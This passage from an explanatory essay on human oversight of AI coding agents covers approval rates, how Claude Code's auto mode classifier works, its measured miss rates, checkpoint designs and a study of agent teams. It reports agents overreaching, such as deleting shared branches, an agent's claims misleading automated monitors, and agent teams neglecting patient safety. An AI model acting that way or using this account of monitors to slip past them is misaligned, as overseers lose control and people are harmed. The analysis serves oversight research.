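Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise as they gain experience. New users act as gates, in Baum and Laux's terms. They approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users act as switches, letting the agent work and stepping in when it needs correcting.

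The figures suggest that experienced users haven't stopped paying attention. They don't show that these users are safer, because the study didn't measure how many harmful actions either group let through. Many interruptions also had little to do with safety. In 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. Someone who interrupts nine turns in 100 also lets the other 91 run, and any of those could contain a serious mistake.

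Experience may not cause the difference either. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each action. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start, since those who distrust it are more likely to stop using it.

Software work is unusually easy to supervise this way because programmers can test and compare code before they release it. In fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it, users may be slower to stop approving each action, or may have to supervise differently.

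Anthropic also looked at nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Claude classified 73% of the actions as having some human involvement and 0.8% as irreversible. The first figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. The second amounts to about 8,000 actions in the sample. People were involved in 67% of actions on complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest ones.

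Claude Code partly makes up for this by stopping to ask questions. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. The questions direct people's attention to points where the model is unsure, but they cannot help when it is confidently wrong.

Anthropic concludes from these findings that governments should not require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells agents and would benefit from such a policy, but its advice fits the evidence that extra approvals can make reviewers less attentive. The study gives less support to the company's alternative, ensuring that people can monitor agents and intervene. Zhu and Cai warn against treating "an available takeover button as proof of effective control", and the interruption rate alone cannot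 show that users intervene when they should.

### What a 93% approval rate means

Claude Code users accept 93% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company links frequent requests to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The 93% is the share of all requests that people approved, so it doesn't show how many harmful actions they let through. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and the user approves 930. A careful user might refuse all 10 harmful actions and 60 harmless but unnecessary ones, while a careless user might refuse 70 harmless actions and approve all 10 harmful ones.

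The high approval rate shows that most requests interrupt people for something they will allow. It doesn't prove that users are tired, because an attentive person would also approve most requests from a good agent. To find out how many harmful actions people miss, a company would have to check approved actions independently or plant known errors among the requests.

### How auto mode works

Users who tire of approving actions can put the agent in a sandbox, but it then can't use the network or other systems unless they set up access. They can also turn off all permission requests, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations. The company's auto mode is a compromise that lets most actions through and sends the rest to a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each one.

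1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions that the user has specifically allowed in advance, but auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as permission to run any command.
2. The agent can edit files inside the project it is working on. Programmers normally keep a record of every version of these files, so they can review the changes later.
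3. The classifier judges everything else, including commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. A quick first check leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second check reasons about it and makes the final decision.
4. When the classifier blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode stops the agent and asks the user what to do. If the agent is running without a screen on which to ask, auto mode ends the session.

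The classifier blocks a risky action unless the user authorised it, even if the action would help with the task. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate versions of a program's code), and the agent tried to delete branches on a shared server. Auto mode would block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer and the deletion could not be undone.

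The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because these could mislead it, as Claude's claims about a simulation misled some automated monitors in the cybersecurity tests. It also doesn't receive the files and web pages the agent has read, because an attacker could have hidden instructions in them. A separate program scans that material and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

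This independence limits what the classifier can check. If the agent tries to cancel a particular job on a shared computer, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the right job or guessed.

### What auto mode catches and misses

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work, 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside the company.

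| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check cuts the number of wrongly blocked actions from about 850 to 40 in 10,000, but it also lets through more of the dangerous actions. With both checks, the classifier missed about nine of the 52 overreaching actions. Because there were so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The 52 cases also exclude any overreach that nobody noticed, because they came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

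These rates matter a lot when harmful actions are rare. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions with 10 harmful ones, the hypothetical human reviewer caught seven and raised about 500 false alarms. At the rates Anthropic measured, the classifier would catch about eight and raise about 40 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in six would be real instead of one in 72. It would also save the reviewer 83 hours.

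Anthropic nonetheless says that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". The classifier has to infer what the user meant by a request, and in most of the misses Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, if a user asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change to a program, the classifier might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

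The earlier formula for the value of approval shows that human review can be worth its cost even after a classifier has checked an action, if errors are expensive enough. Suppose a classifier that misses 17% of errors checks the production changes in that example, where 1% are wrong and each error causes a lasting loss of $90,000. The errors it misses would still cost an average of $153 per change. A person who caught 80% of them would save about $122 per change, and each review costs $25. The reviewer might relax because the classifier had already allowed the change, but the review would be worth its cost even if the reviewer caught only one in six of the missed errors.

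For the smaller actions in that example, where the lasting loss is 4,500 dollars, the same reviewer would save only about 6 dollars. Human approval was worth 36 dollars per action without the classifier, so the classifier makes approval unnecessary for these actions but not for the production changes. Anthropic similarly recommends auto mode for people who would otherwise turn off all permission requests, and for tasks where approving each action adds too little safety to be worth the trouble.

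### Checkpoints and the people who staff them

Singapore's framework leaves more of the decisions to people. IMDA recommends checkpoints for high-stakes and irreversible actions, and also for unusual ones, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Similarly, an agent that pays suppliers could stop at an invoice three times a supplier's normal bill, even if the amount was below the general threshold. Users can also add their own checkpoints. If no approver is available, the system should refuse the action.

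IMDA also advises organisations to keep approval requests short, make the risk clear, and let reviewers edit a plan instead of only accepting or rejecting it. For high-risk actions, organisations can require reviewers to give a written reason before they approve or reject. Requiring a reason for both decisions avoids discouraging rejections.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the reviewer all the changes together. A clerk who saw the day's supplier payments on one screen before the money went out would be more likely to question forty invoices just under the 5,000-euro ceiling.

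IMDA suggests tracking two signs of inattention, override rates and response times. Response times can be more informative. If a request takes 20 seconds to read and a reviewer approves 60 of them in ten minutes, the reviewer cannot have read them all. A long response time is much weaker evidence that the reviewer read the request, since they may have been doing something else.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend looking at how these measures change. Reviewers may be losing attention if they get faster while their approval rate stays the same, spend no longer on complicated actions than on simple ones, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Reviewers who know what is being measured can learn to produce the expected results, for example by waiting before they click.

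### CodeBuddy's permissions

The Chinese technology company Tencent combines checkpoints with approvals that remain in effect. Its engineers use CodeBuddy, an agent that can plan, write, test and release software. In a case study, IMDA describes CodeBuddy's default permissions, which differ from those of Claude Code's auto mode.

| Action | Claude Code's auto mode | CodeBuddy |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | Allowed | Allowed |
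| Edit a project file | Allowed | A person approves, for that session only |
| Run a command | The classifier decides, unless a rule already allows it | A person approves, permanently for that project or command |
| Request something from the web | The classifier decides | A person approves |
| Use an outside tool | The classifier decides | Rules allow it, forbid it or require approval |

CodeBuddy leaves more decisions to a person but saves some of them for reuse. If an agent runs the same test command 200 times, the engineer may need to approve only the first run, which authorizes the other 199 in advance. This works well if the command always does the same thing. It's less safe if the command's effect depends on the files it reads, because the engineer has approved future effects without seeing them.

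Tencent's CodeBuddy tries to reduce this risk with automatic monitoring. If someone has permanently allowed a command that fetches a web page, and the agent later adds an instruction to write an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again. It also explains complicated commands and their side effects in plain language. This helps engineers who can't read the command, but they must then rely on the agent's account of what it is about to do, the kind of account that auto mode's classifier is designed to ignore.

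Companies and users can make CodeBuddy's permissions looser for a prototype and stricter for a project that contains passwords or customer data. The case study doesn't report how many harmful actions these permissions stop, so it can't show whether engineers catch more than auto mode's classifier does.

### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own AI models, which aims to keep people in control of them. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

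THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft's draft code ranks human control above an agent's capability, autonomy and task completion. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. For example, an agent that followed this code would stop if a website refused it access and report that it could not finish.

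Such behaviour would make checkpoints more useful, because people could rely on an agent to stop at them. It would also help where nobody had thought to set a checkpoint. But a code is a weaker safeguard than a blocked connection, because a model might not follow it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there is no evidence yet of how well its models will follow it. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the company wants the code to guide model development from 2027.

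### Does AI checking AI count as human oversight?

If human oversight means that people monitor a system and can correct or stop it, a classifier that blocks commands doesn't provide it. The classifier can't be held responsible for harm it fails to prevent, and it can't give anyone a decision made by a human. A classifier alone would probably not satisfy the EU's AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems.

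Descriptions of an agent's autonomy level can obscure whether a human or another AI system supervises it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines a user as a human or an AI system that asks an agent to do something, so an agent whose "user" approves its important actions may have no person checking it. A company that claims to have an approver should specify whether the approver is human.

AI checks arguably count as human oversight because people can use them as a tool. In auto mode, people write the rules on what to block, decide which outside systems to trust and deal with the agent after repeated refusals. This resembles the finance manager who sets a payment ceiling and lets software enforce it. Under Baum and Laux's definition, the arrangement can be anticipatory oversight if people also inspect how the agent behaves and revise the rules in response. IMDA similarly lists agents that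 monitor other agents among the measures that should complement human oversight.

The second answer is better for the arrangement as a whole, but only if someone inspects the results. Auto mode prompts the user for help after blocking several actions, but gives no warning when it wrongly allows a harmful one. An agent could delete the wrong files without ever being blocked, and the user would find out only by noticing the damage or reading the log. Someone therefore has to regularly check the allowed actions for errors.

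That person also has to retest the monitor when the agents change. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. A monitor's miss rate may therefore be higher on new agents than it was in tests on older ones.

Adding more AI reviewers does not necessarily help. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. In one task, the agents were told to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while catching at least 95% of cases and keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

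The agents had to choose between keeping to the budget and treating every patient with sepsis, because no software could do both. Treating a patient cost 4,000 dollars and discharging one cost 500, so the budget for the 100 test patients covered treatment for at most 14. Since 28 of the 100 had sepsis, even perfect software would have missed half the cases if it kept to the budget.

Teams of agents put less weight on the patients than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models studied, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the finished system was safe, and when they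 saw a problem outside their own part, they more often ignored it or left it to others.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. The most reliable fix was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, with the power to change any part of the system, and to have the manager agent write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. Making one agent responsible without writing down the requirements also helped, but less consistently.

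The safety lead was itself an AI agent, so the experiment shows how to make a team of agents behave more like a single agent, but not how people could control the team. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test a human in that role. A human lead could not read everything nine agents do, but could write the safety requirements, test the finished software before a hospital used it, and answer for the result.
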